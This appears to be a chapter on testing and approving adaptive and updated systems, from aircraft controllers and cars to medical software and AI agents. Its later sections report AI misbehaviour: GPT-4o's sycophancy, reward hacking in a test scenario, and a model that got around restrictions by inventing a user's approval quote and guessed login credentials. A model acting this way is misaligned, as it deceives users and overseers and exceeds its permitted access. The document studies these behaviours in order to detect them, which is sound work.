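In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that kept learning in flight. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and the network added corrections when the aircraft didn't respond as the controller's model predicted. To test recovery, engineers used software to freeze one horizontal tail surface in flight, as if it had jammed. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network's corrections.

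In a 2007 NASA paper, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported mixed results. The network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response after the simulated failure, but pilots tended to overcorrect in roll, which made the aircraft rock from side to side. A network that changes the aircraft's response while the pilot is still adapting to it may make this overcorrection worse. A simulation in which the pilot always reacts the same way could miss the problem.

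NASA ran the network on a separate processor from the main control laws, and a limiter let its corrections change slowly but blocked sudden jumps. If the network's commands kept exceeding what the limiter allowed, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller. The pilot could also cancel the simulated failure. These precautions made the flights acceptably safe, but the results provide little evidence of how the network would behave without them.

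### Scenario coevolution

A fixed scenario set will gradually become too easy for a system that learns from its failures. Gabor and colleagues propose scenario coevolution, in which the set becomes harder as the system improves. A search finds scenarios that the current version handles badly, developers train the system on them, and the search starts again with the improved version. The earlier scenarios stay in the set so that testers can detect whether the system has lost an ability it once had.

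The final test needs a separate set of scenarios, because the system has trained on much of the existing set. Gabor and colleagues suggest starting work on the separate set when developers stop adapting the system to general scenarios and adaptation to a particular customer's site begins. They acknowledge that independent data is usually scarce. The separate set loses its independence if developers use the system's failures on it for retraining and then rerun the same scenarios.

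A "cool-down" gradually tightens the limits on how much a system may adapt. For a car's braking delay, developers might allow changes of up to 0.5 seconds in the laboratory, 0.1 seconds when they set the car up for its owner, and 0.02 seconds a month in use. The monthly limit also needs a cap on the total change. Otherwise, the delay could grow by half a second in about two years without exceeding the monthly limit.

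#### The factory experiment

Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain*, tested the hardening part of this idea in a small simulation. A robot moves around a 7-by-8 grid, carrying five items between five workstations in the right order. Only the positions of four obstacles change between scenarios. The robot learns by trial and error, gaining 100 points for each valid pick-up or delivery and losing 100 for each collision and 1 for each ordinary move.

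One version of the robot trained on random layouts. The other trained on 500 layouts produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the layouts where the robot scored worst and created new ones by combining and altering them. After this second version had trained once on each layout, the algorithm ran for another 500 generations against the improved robot. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, and both versions were tested on 1,000 random layouts.

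The robot trained on evolved layouts completed more of the test layouts and had a higher average score than the one trained on random layouts. Its advantage in score shrank but remained when Gabor and colleagues compared the two methods by computing time, including the time spent on the search. Short searches of five or ten generations gave little benefit over random training. The 100 hardest evolved layouts were also much harder than 100 random ones for a robot trained only on random layouts, so their difficulty did not come only from the weaknesses of the robot they evolved against.

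This is useful evidence about training, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe. A run counts as a success if the robot eventually processes every item, even if it hits several obstacles on the way, whereas a safety test would have to count any collision as a failure. The penalty for a collision is only about 6% of the roughly 1,800 points that a perfect run earns for pick-ups and deliveries.

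The experiment also leaves out the rest of the method. The algorithm kept only the 500 hardest layouts, so it could discard earlier ones that the robot had since mastered, and nobody tested a robot that continued to learn in use. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one setting, in which every action has a predictable result. There are only about 230,000 ways to place four obstacles on the 50 available squares, so they could have run the trained robot on all of them and counted every failure, which is rarely possible with real systems.

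### A simple fallback

Developers can also limit the harm a system can do even if they don't know what it will learn. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, does this with a monitor and a fallback like those that Sifakis and Harel recommend. The fallback is a simpler controller that has been verified. The monitor switches to it just before the system would enter a state in which the fallback could no longer keep it safe.

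For a cut-in, the monitor can switch to a simple braking controller when the measured gap falls to

v(c + t) + v²/2a + e

where v is the closing speed, c the time between checks, t the fallback's reaction time, a its braking rate and e the largest error in measuring the gap. At 15 km/h, with checks every 0.1 seconds, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 3 metres per second squared and an error of up to half a metre, the fallback takes over at 4.6 metres.

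The car will then avoid contact in any cut-in that begins with a gap of more than 4.6 metres at this closing speed, whatever the learned controller has experienced or tries to do with the brakes. This result is stronger than sampling histories could give, but it depends on the other car holding its speed, the brakes working as specified and the monitor running on time. It also covers only collisions with the vehicle ahead, so another monitor would have to prevent the learned controller from steering into the next lane.

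The monitor also has to detect the other vehicle. Suppose heavy spray delays radar detection by half a second. A car that cuts in 5 metres ahead is 2.9 metres away when the monitor first detects it, but the fallback needs 3.7 metres, so the vehicles collide even if the fallback has been proved to brake correctly. If the monitor and the learned controller use the same camera, a single perception failure can disable both.

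A fallback can cause a learning system to learn unsafe behaviour. If the fallback prevents a crash whenever the learning system brakes too late, the system may not learn to brake earlier. Developers should therefore make the learning rule count each takeover as a failure. Testers also need to check what happens when the fallback returns control, because the car could switch repeatedly between the two controllers.

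### Checking a model during use

Simplex relies on one fallback that engineers verify in advance. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) presents ENTRUST, a method that instead checks new settings while the system is running. ENTRUST uses model checking, in which a program works out whether a requirement holds in a mathematical model of the system.

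Before release, engineers verify that the adaptation mechanism has nine general properties, for example that the controller never gets stuck and eventually carries out every plan it makes. They also verify that the controller switches to a failsafe setting if it can't find an acceptable one in time. During use, sensors supply the values that engineers could not know in advance. After a significant change, the controller updates its model, checks the possible settings against the requirements and chooses the best one that passes. It then adds the result to the system's safety case.

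Calinescu and colleagues tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every 10 metres travelled, the vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements, and its sensors could use no more than 120 joules. It could switch sensors on and off and change speed. If the controller found no acceptable setting within two seconds, the vehicle had to stop. At first it used sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 metres per second. The researchers then lowered the sensors' measurement rates and later restored them.

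| Sensors slowed | Accurate measurements per 10 metres without adapting | Setting ENTRUST chose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 | 13 | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s |
| Sensor 2 | 15 | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s |
| Sensors 2 and 3 | 7 | Sensor 1 at 2.1 m/s |

After each recovery, the vehicle was able to return to its original setting because the controller periodically switched the faulty sensors back on briefly to check whether they worked. This is a good example of a recovery test because it covers the return to normal as well as the response to the fault.

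The guarantee applies to the model, so it holds for the real vehicle only if the model is accurate enough. After sensor 3 slowed down, the model predicted that the new setting would give 21 accurate measurements per 10 metres, just above the required 20. If that prediction was 10% too high, the vehicle would take only 19. The requirement also applies to the expected number of measurements, so some 10-metre stretches can have fewer than 20 even if the model is perfect. Calinescu and colleagues also assume that the requirements are right and that the vehicle correctly carries out the controller's instructions, and both assumptions need separate evidence.

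Time is another constraint. Checking all 147 combinations of sensors and speed took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop. Six sensors would give 1,323 combinations, and at 10 milliseconds each, checking them would take about 13 seconds. That is far beyond the two-second limit, so the vehicle would stop after every significant change. Calinescu and colleagues say the present version suits systems with up to hundreds of settings, and they expect faster methods to handle more.

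Stopping is usually a safe choice for a slow underwater vehicle. In Calinescu and colleagues' other example, a currency-trading system, the failsafe is to place no orders. A car on a motorway has no failsafe this simple, and in two seconds it would get more than 8 metres closer to the vehicle in the cut-in example. ENTRUST is therefore better suited to slower decisions, such as choosing which sensors to use, than to emergency braking. Calinescu and colleagues exclude real-time control from its scope.

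### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators have so far concentrated on systems that stop learning before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its second guidance paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers models that developers train in advance and freeze for approval, but not learning in operation. Developers have to define the operating domain, show that their data represents it, and verify both the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI.

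The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed when they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. It treats these as separate safety problems and recommends gaining experience gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so following it is not enough for a manufacturer to gain approval.

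These documents allow some forms of adaptation. A controller that switches between settings by fixed rules can count as a frozen system in this sense, because engineers can verify the rules and test every setting before approval. Calinescu and colleagues cite British rules that allowed drones of up to 20 kg to use self-adaptation in some functions, including collision avoidance, as long as the drone stayed within its operator's sight. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, describes how to contain a complex aircraft function with a monitor and a fallback, much as Simplex does.

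Freezing a system keeps its test results valid for longer, but gives up some benefits of adaptation. A frozen controller can't learn to fly an aircraft with damage its developers never anticipated, an ability the F-15 experiments were meant to develop. A manufacturer that wants this ability would have to show that the network can't make an undamaged aircraft unsafe, and that it helps often enough after real damage to justify the added risk. The F-15 flights came closer to showing the first, because the limiter restricted what the network could do. They provided much less evidence for the second, because they covered only a few simulated failures and the network improved control in one axis while pilots had trouble with another.

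## Retesting after an update

Even a frozen system changes when its developer releases a new version. Suppose the car passed 2,995 random cut-ins, enough to claim with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 0.1% of them. If the developer then changes the software, those results support a claim about the new version only if something limits how much it can differ from the old one.

### The ε + δ bound

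If the old version fails in at most a share ε of situations, and the two versions behave differently in at most a share δ, the new version fails in at most

ε + δ

of situations. Wherever the new version fails, either the old one behaves the same way and fails too, or the two behave differently. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every difference as a new failure. Some differences are harmless and others are repairs:

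new failure rate = old failure rate + share newly broken − share repaired

Developers can estimate δ by running both versions on the same randomly drawn inputs, but at first sight this saves no testing. For the bounds on ε and δ to hold together with 95% confidence, each must hold with 97.5% confidence, and bounding each at 0.1% then takes about 3,700 runs. Even if the old version passed every run and the new version never differed from it, the developer could only bound the new version's failure rate at 0.2%. Testing the new version directly on 2,995 cut-ins without a failure would give a bound of 0.1%.

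Comparison is worth doing when it takes much less work than testing. It needs no pass criterion, so nobody has to decide what the car should have done, and it can use recorded sensor data. If both versions give identical commands throughout a million recorded encounters, δ is at most about 0.0004%, and the old bound still applies almost unchanged. Identical commands would have produced the same drive, so the recording remains valid to the end. Once the commands differ, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and only a simulation or a real drive can show whether the new version passes.

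Two versions of a neural network rarely give exactly the same output, so developers usually count only differences that change the verdict. They should first compare repeated runs of the old version, because a scenario that fails 30% of the time gives different verdicts in 42% of pairs of runs even when the software hasn't changed.

#### Small changes with large effects

The size of a code change is a poor guide to δ. The car that brakes half a second later may differ from its predecessor by a single number, yet at a closing speed of 15 km/h it hits any car that cuts in between 5 and 7 metres ahead. If 2% of cut-ins leave a gap of 5 to 10 metres, spread evenly over that range, δ is 0.8% and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. A programmer could also rewrite most of the code to make it faster without changing any of the car's decisions.

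Retraining is harder to judge, because a network uses the same internal numbers for many purposes. Extra training on night-time images changes numbers that the network also uses in daytime. Engineers can't tell from the new images which daytime scenes the network will now handle differently.

#### Comparing wins and losses

When the versions do differ, testers can ask which did better. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses this for AI agents that modify themselves and have to decide whether to keep a change. Both versions attempt the same tasks. If d is the share of tasks on which their verdicts differ, and q is the share of those that the new version wins, then

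improvement in pass rate = (2q − 1)d

The paper sets cautious lower limits on d, the share of tasks on which the two versions differ, and q, the share of those tasks that the new version wins, then combines them into a lower limit on the improvement. Suppose the versions differ on 40 of 3,000 tasks and the new one wins 30 of those. The observed improvement is 0.67 percentage points, but at 95% confidence the lower limit is only about 0.12 points. With 26 wins and 14 losses, the lower limit on q falls below one half, and the calculation doesn't support any improvement.

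For a safety claim, the tasks that a system newly fails after an update are worth examining even when it newly passes more. Ten new failures among 3,000 tasks could all involve the same situation, such as cyclists at dusk, and the system could then be less safe for those cyclists despite improving on average.

### From the change to the release

Developers start by working out what the change could affect. If they alter the braking delay, they need to rerun every scenario in which the car brakes, including those with a lorry close behind. They can trace which scenarios use an altered piece of conventional code, but retraining the network that interprets camera images affects nearly every scenario.

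When there isn't time to rerun every scenario, robustness scores help testers choose which to run. At a closing speed of 15 km/h, an extra half-second of delay shortens the gap by 2.1 metres, so the first cut-ins to rerun are those that the old version passed with less than 2.1 metres to spare. Every scenario that any earlier version failed should also be rerun, because old faults sometimes return when developers merge changes.

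New scenarios should cover the change and its likely side effects. If an update makes the car stop for school buses, testers need scenarios with buses at awkward angles, half hidden behind other traffic. They also need scenarios with yellow lorries and parked, empty buses, since the update may also make the car stop needlessly.

The next step is shadow mode, in which the new version runs in cars that the old version is driving. It receives the same sensor data but controls nothing. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day gives a good estimate of δ, weighted by real exposure, within a day. But if the versions disagree in 0.5% of encounters, someone has to sort through 500 disagreements a day. Shadow mode also can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version, because they see only the old one.

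A staged release tries an update on a small part of the fleet first. If 1% of the fleet runs the new version for a week, it will have about 7,000 encounters. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters will almost certainly appear, while one that occurs once in a million has a 0.7% chance of appearing. The first stage therefore protects against common faults but provides little evidence about rare ones. Detecting those requires running the update on a much larger share of the fleet.

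Developers also need a way to roll back to the old version, and they need to test the rollback. It may fail if the new version has changed how the car stores its maps or settings. It also takes time, during which the faulty version still controls the car.

### Using the old version's record

Often a developer hasn't measured δ but has reasons to think that the new version is no worse. IEC 61508, the industrial standard, accepts past service as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this rule may be too strict, because small changes can ruin reliability but seldom do, and the rule discards evidence where it is scarcest. They calculate how far an assessor can rely on the old record if they believe, with probability φ, that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

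They give six examples of grounds for such a belief. In one, engineers have removed known faults. In another, they have added an independent monitor that can only intervene to make the system safe, so the new system should fail only in cases where the old one did. In a third, the tests deliberately include difficult situations more often than real use does. Some doubt remains in each case, for example because bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs.

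Salako and colleagues' main numerical example is a car that has driven in one city and is about to start in another, but the same mathematics applies to an update. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets a goal of one fatal event in 10 billion miles in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for it than the first. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car will have at most one fatal event per 100 million miles in the second city. Without the first city's record, the car would need to drive about 75 million miles in the second city without a death. By their formula, if the car has already driven 460 million miles in the first city without a death, it needs only about 17 million in the second.

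Beyond some point, more good experience in the first city lowers confidence in the claim about the second. Before the car has driven at all in the second city, confidence is about 89% with a very short record from the first, 94% after 460 million miles and 86% after 10 billion. The fall occurs because conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, is based on the worst case that the assessor's statements allow. An assessor who is 95% confident that the car is no worse in the second city leaves 5% of doubt, and all of that doubt could apply to the case where the car was nearly perfect in the first. As the record grows, that case becomes more probable, and so does the doubt attached to it.

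If the assessor is only 80% confident in the change, the record from the first city does not reduce the amount of testing needed. The record helps only if the assessor has better grounds for trusting the change than for trusting the car.

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) remove the paradox by requiring a stronger belief that, however safe the old version was, the new one is at least as safe with probability φ. Adding a safety monitor can justify this belief. Better development methods may not, since they show only that new systems tend to be better than old ones, and this old one may have been unusually good. Under the stronger belief, a longer failure-free record for the old version always increases confidence in the new one, but only up to a limit. With φ at 95% and an endless record without failures, confidence in the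 new version approaches 95% before it has driven anywhere. Reaching 99% would take about 167 million miles of driving by the new version itself.

The whole argument therefore depends on φ, which Salako and colleagues would base on how often similar changes have done harm. By the rule for judging a development method by its past successes, 18 harmless updates in a row would justify setting φ at 95%. But applying the rule requires knowing that those updates were harmless, and a developer who tested them only lightly would not know this.

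### How small errors add up

A system can get worse over many updates even if each update is soundly tested. Suppose a developer proposes 20 updates, all harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing its test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only one update in ten is harmful, the chance is about 10%. To keep it below 5% when all 20 are harmful, the developer can reduce each harmful update's chance of passing from 5% to 0.25%. If the test must rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more, this doubles the number of failure-free runs required for each update, from 2,995 to 5,989.

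The second problem is that small permitted losses can add up, even without any statistical error. Tests can't show that two versions are exactly equal, so approval rules usually tolerate a small loss. If each update may lose 0.5 percentage points compared with the version before, 20 updates can lose 10 points in total without breaking the rule.

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that can occur when a new drug slightly worse than the standard treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and the process repeats. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same effect in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better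 on one measure and at most 5 percentage points worse on the other.

They simulated a manufacturer that proposes one update after another, and compared several policies for approving them:

- "Blind" approves everything, and "Fixed" keeps the first version for ever.
- "Baseline" compares each update with the first version.
- "Reset" compares it with the latest approved version.
- "BAC", short for bad approval count, compares it with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps, by rationing how much error the tests in that window may allow in total.
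- "BABR" works similarly but permits more error after an update has proved clearly better than the previous benchmark.

The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved version over 50 simulations of each case. In the first case, every proposal slightly worsens one measure and improves the other by half as much. In the second, proposals improve for a while, then alternate between getting worse and getting better. In the third, the manufacturer retrains the same model on a growing set of patients.

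| Policy | Slow decline | Ups and downs | Growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | Not reported | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

The two most obvious rules, Baseline and Reset, fail in opposite cases. Reset allows a slow decline because each step is small. Baseline prevents that, but once the software has improved well beyond the first version, Baseline lets later versions lose most of the improvement. Comparing each update with all earlier approved versions avoids both problems.

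The stricter policies approved good updates later, so patients diagnosed in the meantime got the older, weaker software. The final figures don't reflect this delay, but it lowered average sensitivity over the whole period. With growing data, that average was 92.2% under Blind, 84.0% under Reset and 82.5% under BAC. The third column also shows how much a manufacturer can lose by never updating.

These results assume that patients stay the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let the ranking of the versions change over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the first version left unchanged. An update that looked better during its test was worse afterwards. They recommend checking that rankings are reasonably stable before using such a policy. They also acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit. As one remedy,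 they suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

The simplest protection for a car is to set a minimum level of performance. The developer compares each new version with both the latest approved version and the best one approved so far, and limits the total loss of performance allowed over any series of updates.

### Wearing out a scenario set

Every policy in that study involves testing updates on data from new patients. Developers who reuse one scenario set face a further problem, because they choose changes partly by how well the updated system scores on that set.

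Suppose a developer tries 100 versions that would all pass 90% of random scenarios, and tests each on 400. Chance alone moves a version's score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 100 will be close to 94%. The developer releases that version and reports 94%, but it will pass about 90% of 400 new scenarios. Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if no test scenario has entered the training data. In practice, versions of the same car tend to fail the same scenarios, so this inflation is smaller. Tuning a version in response to individual failures can make it much larger.

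Fresh scenarios remove the inflation, provided the developer draws them after finalizing the version to be tested. A reserved set also removes it on first use, but loses some of its value with each reuse, even if the developer sees only a single score. The Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, slows this loss by revealing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin.

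Feng, Emerson and Simon point out that methods that reuse test data can't evaluate a change that relies on information nobody had collected. If an update adds a thermal camera to the car, the old recordings contain no thermal data to test it with.

Developers should still rerun old scenarios, but they should report the pass rate on them separately from any estimate of the failure rate on the road.

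### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of being truthful or helpful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

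The company had tested the update in several ways. Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. A small group of users received the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it. Experts also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

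None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published specification has an entire section against sycophancy. This was therefore a gap in verification, because OpenAI had no test for a requirement it had already written down.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ε + δ bound accounts for such interactions only if testers apply it to the combined model. If one change alters 1% of a model's answers and another alters a different 1%, the two together can alter far more than 2%. OpenAI evaluated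 the combined model but did not test it for sycophancy.

The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked, because it relied partly on users' ratings and the training had just started rewarding the model for good ratings. A model that has learned to flatter people will do well in training and on the test. A worn-out scenario set has the same problem. A larger A/B test would have produced the same wrong answer with more confidence, and a slower release might not have helped either if the company was still watching the same ratings.

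A metamorphic check could have measured the problem with little effort. Testers ask each factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's mistaken opinion added, and count how often the answer shifts towards the opinion. Comparing the counts for the old and new versions would have shown whether the update had made the problem worse.

OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which took effect quickly. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and added sycophancy tests to its release process. It has also said that it will block a launch over behaviour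 problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.

This is the company's own account, and outsiders can't check how strongly the testers objected. But it is unusually specific about which tests passed, and it is unflattering to the company.

### Rules for changing an approved system

OpenAI didn't need permission to change its chatbot, but makers of medical devices, cars and some other AI systems need a new approval for some changes, and regulators have to decide which ones.

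#### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only software that stayed fixed, and reviewed significant updates separately. In 2019 it first described an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer submits this plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each.

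A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them. The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance divides this second part into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The guidance isn't binding, so manufacturers can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

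ContaCT, for example, is software that checks brain scans for blocked arteries. Feng, Emerson and Simon report that its sensitivity was 87% when the FDA approved it. A plan for such a product could allow retraining on more scans and specify the tests in advance. If the plan lets each version be 5 percentage points worse than the last, four updates could lower sensitivity to 67%. Adding a minimum of, say, 85% would prevent this. Deciding the tests before seeing the new version also keeps the manufacturer from choosing a test that the update happens to pass.

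#### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. According to Recital 128, this covers any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change in the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the original assessment.

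The recital's examples concern the kind of change rather than its effect on behaviour. A new operating system may not change any of the system's decisions, but an hour of retraining may change thousands even if the architecture stays the same. Providers who want to show that retraining hasn't affected compliance will therefore need something like a measured δ.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. By October, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk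 systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

#### Software updates in vehicles

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since January 2021, covers vehicles that permit software updates and concentrates on the manufacturer's process. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates before it can get a vehicle type approved. It must also be able to prove at any time which software runs on which vehicle type and whether an update affects the approval.

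Manufacturers give the software behind each approval an identification number. For steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79, the number starts with "RX79" and ends with a code for the software version, according to the certification company UL. The number addresses the last of the assumptions behind any test result, that the system in use is the one that testers examined.

An update that affects an approval requires an extension or a new approval. In a presentation, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for countries to harmonise their laws so that manufacturers could send such updates to cars already registered. A later series of amendments deals with registered vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a proposed interpretation under which every approval assessed during an update needs its own identification number, unless the manufacturer plans no updates to that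 system.

UL also notes that if an update fails or is interrupted, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state. This protects a car whose installation stops halfway, but if an update installs correctly and drives badly, someone has to notice the bad driving before the update can be withdrawn. A record of versions also doesn't show how well any of them drives. UN Regulation 185 addresses that for automated vehicles.

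## Scenario tests for general-purpose AI agents

Rules for approving changes work best when a manufacturer can state what a product is for. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. The same agent may repair a program and dispute a parking fine. Nobody can specify its operating domain in advance, because users keep finding new uses for it.

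An agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads, including instructions from the business that deploys it, results from its tools, notes it saved in earlier sessions and messages from other agents. Even if the developer has frozen the network, the same request can get a different response next week because one line in the notes has changed. If a car has two settings, testers can run every cut-in scenario with both, but they cannot run an agent's scenarios with every text it might read.

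### Building one agent scenario

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) presents a scenario built to measure how often agents engage in reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

| Part of the scenario | Vaid's choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | Solve a programming problem |
| Tools | List files, read a file, write a file, run the visible tests, submit; at most 20 calls |
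| Temptation | One test expects a wrong answer, so correct code fails it |
| Rule | Do not change or bypass tests, or write code for particular test inputs |
| Honest way out | Submit correct code that fails, or stop and explain the problem |
| Repeated runs | Usually 84 per condition: 14 problems, six runs each |
| Verdict | A program flags suspected cheats, and language models that don't know the condition check them |

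Without the honest way out, an agent would have to break either the rule or its promise to finish the task, and the result would be hard to interpret. Correct code can't pass the faulty test, so the verdict is unusually easy to reach. Even so, only 78% of the program's flags were right in the first experiment. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4% were right in the next six. The checkers also read a random 10% of the submissions the program had not flagged, although, like any AI judge, they could have made mistakes.

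Testers need repeated runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If an agent never cheats in 84 independent runs, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 3.5% on its cheating rate in this scenario. But if the six runs on each problem tend to turn out the same way, there are effectively only 14 independent results, and the bound rises to 19%.

Vaid's agents did not need a user to talk to, but many scenarios require a simulated one. For example, a test of whether an assistant will delete files without permission needs an employee who wants more disk space and gets impatient. Another language model usually plays the employee and may also make up the results that the tools return. Testers then have to read some of the conversations, because the simulated employee might write "do whatever it takes", which arguably gives the assistant permission to delete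 the files.

### Automated auditing

Writing out thousands of such conversations by hand would take too long. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Petri, a tool that automates most of the work. A tester describes a situation in a few sentences, an "auditor" model plays it out with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

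Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an audit of this kind. The auditor ran about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 mostly handwritten descriptions. It could write the model's instructions, play users, invent tool results, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. In some sessions, the model had real tools on an isolated computer. The judge scored every transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user or acting without a required approval.

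The auditor steers towards misaligned behaviour and can try again, so an audit is closer to falsification than to random sampling, and its scores are not failure rates. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. This comparison is fair only if all three models are about equally likely to detect that they are being tested.

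Anthropic lists several weak points in the audit, including very long tasks, teams of agents, languages other than English and tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. The audit could also miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A random sample of 4,100 completions would probably contain no case of the model getting around restrictions, so auditors have to look for this behaviour deliberately.

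Scenarios can also contain loopholes that testers don't know about. In some of the computer tasks Anthropic used for training, the model faced a login screen without a password and earned rewards for guessing one. Anthropic had checked its training tasks with older models, which were not capable enough to find some of the loopholes. When it later built separate tests with a login screen, every Claude model it tested tried to guess the credentials in every run.

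### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid inventing situations by starting from ones that have already occurred. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the old model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
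3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have an AI judge count each kind of misbehaviour, and record the rates as a forecast.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real use and compare.

The last step is to check directly whether test results carry over, which neither of Waymo's studies did. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results.

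Replay correctly forecast the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, gave the right direction in 7 of the 13. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is only limited evidence that replay predicts changes in behaviour. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecast that nothing would change would probably also correlate strongly with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, replay beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. It beat that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

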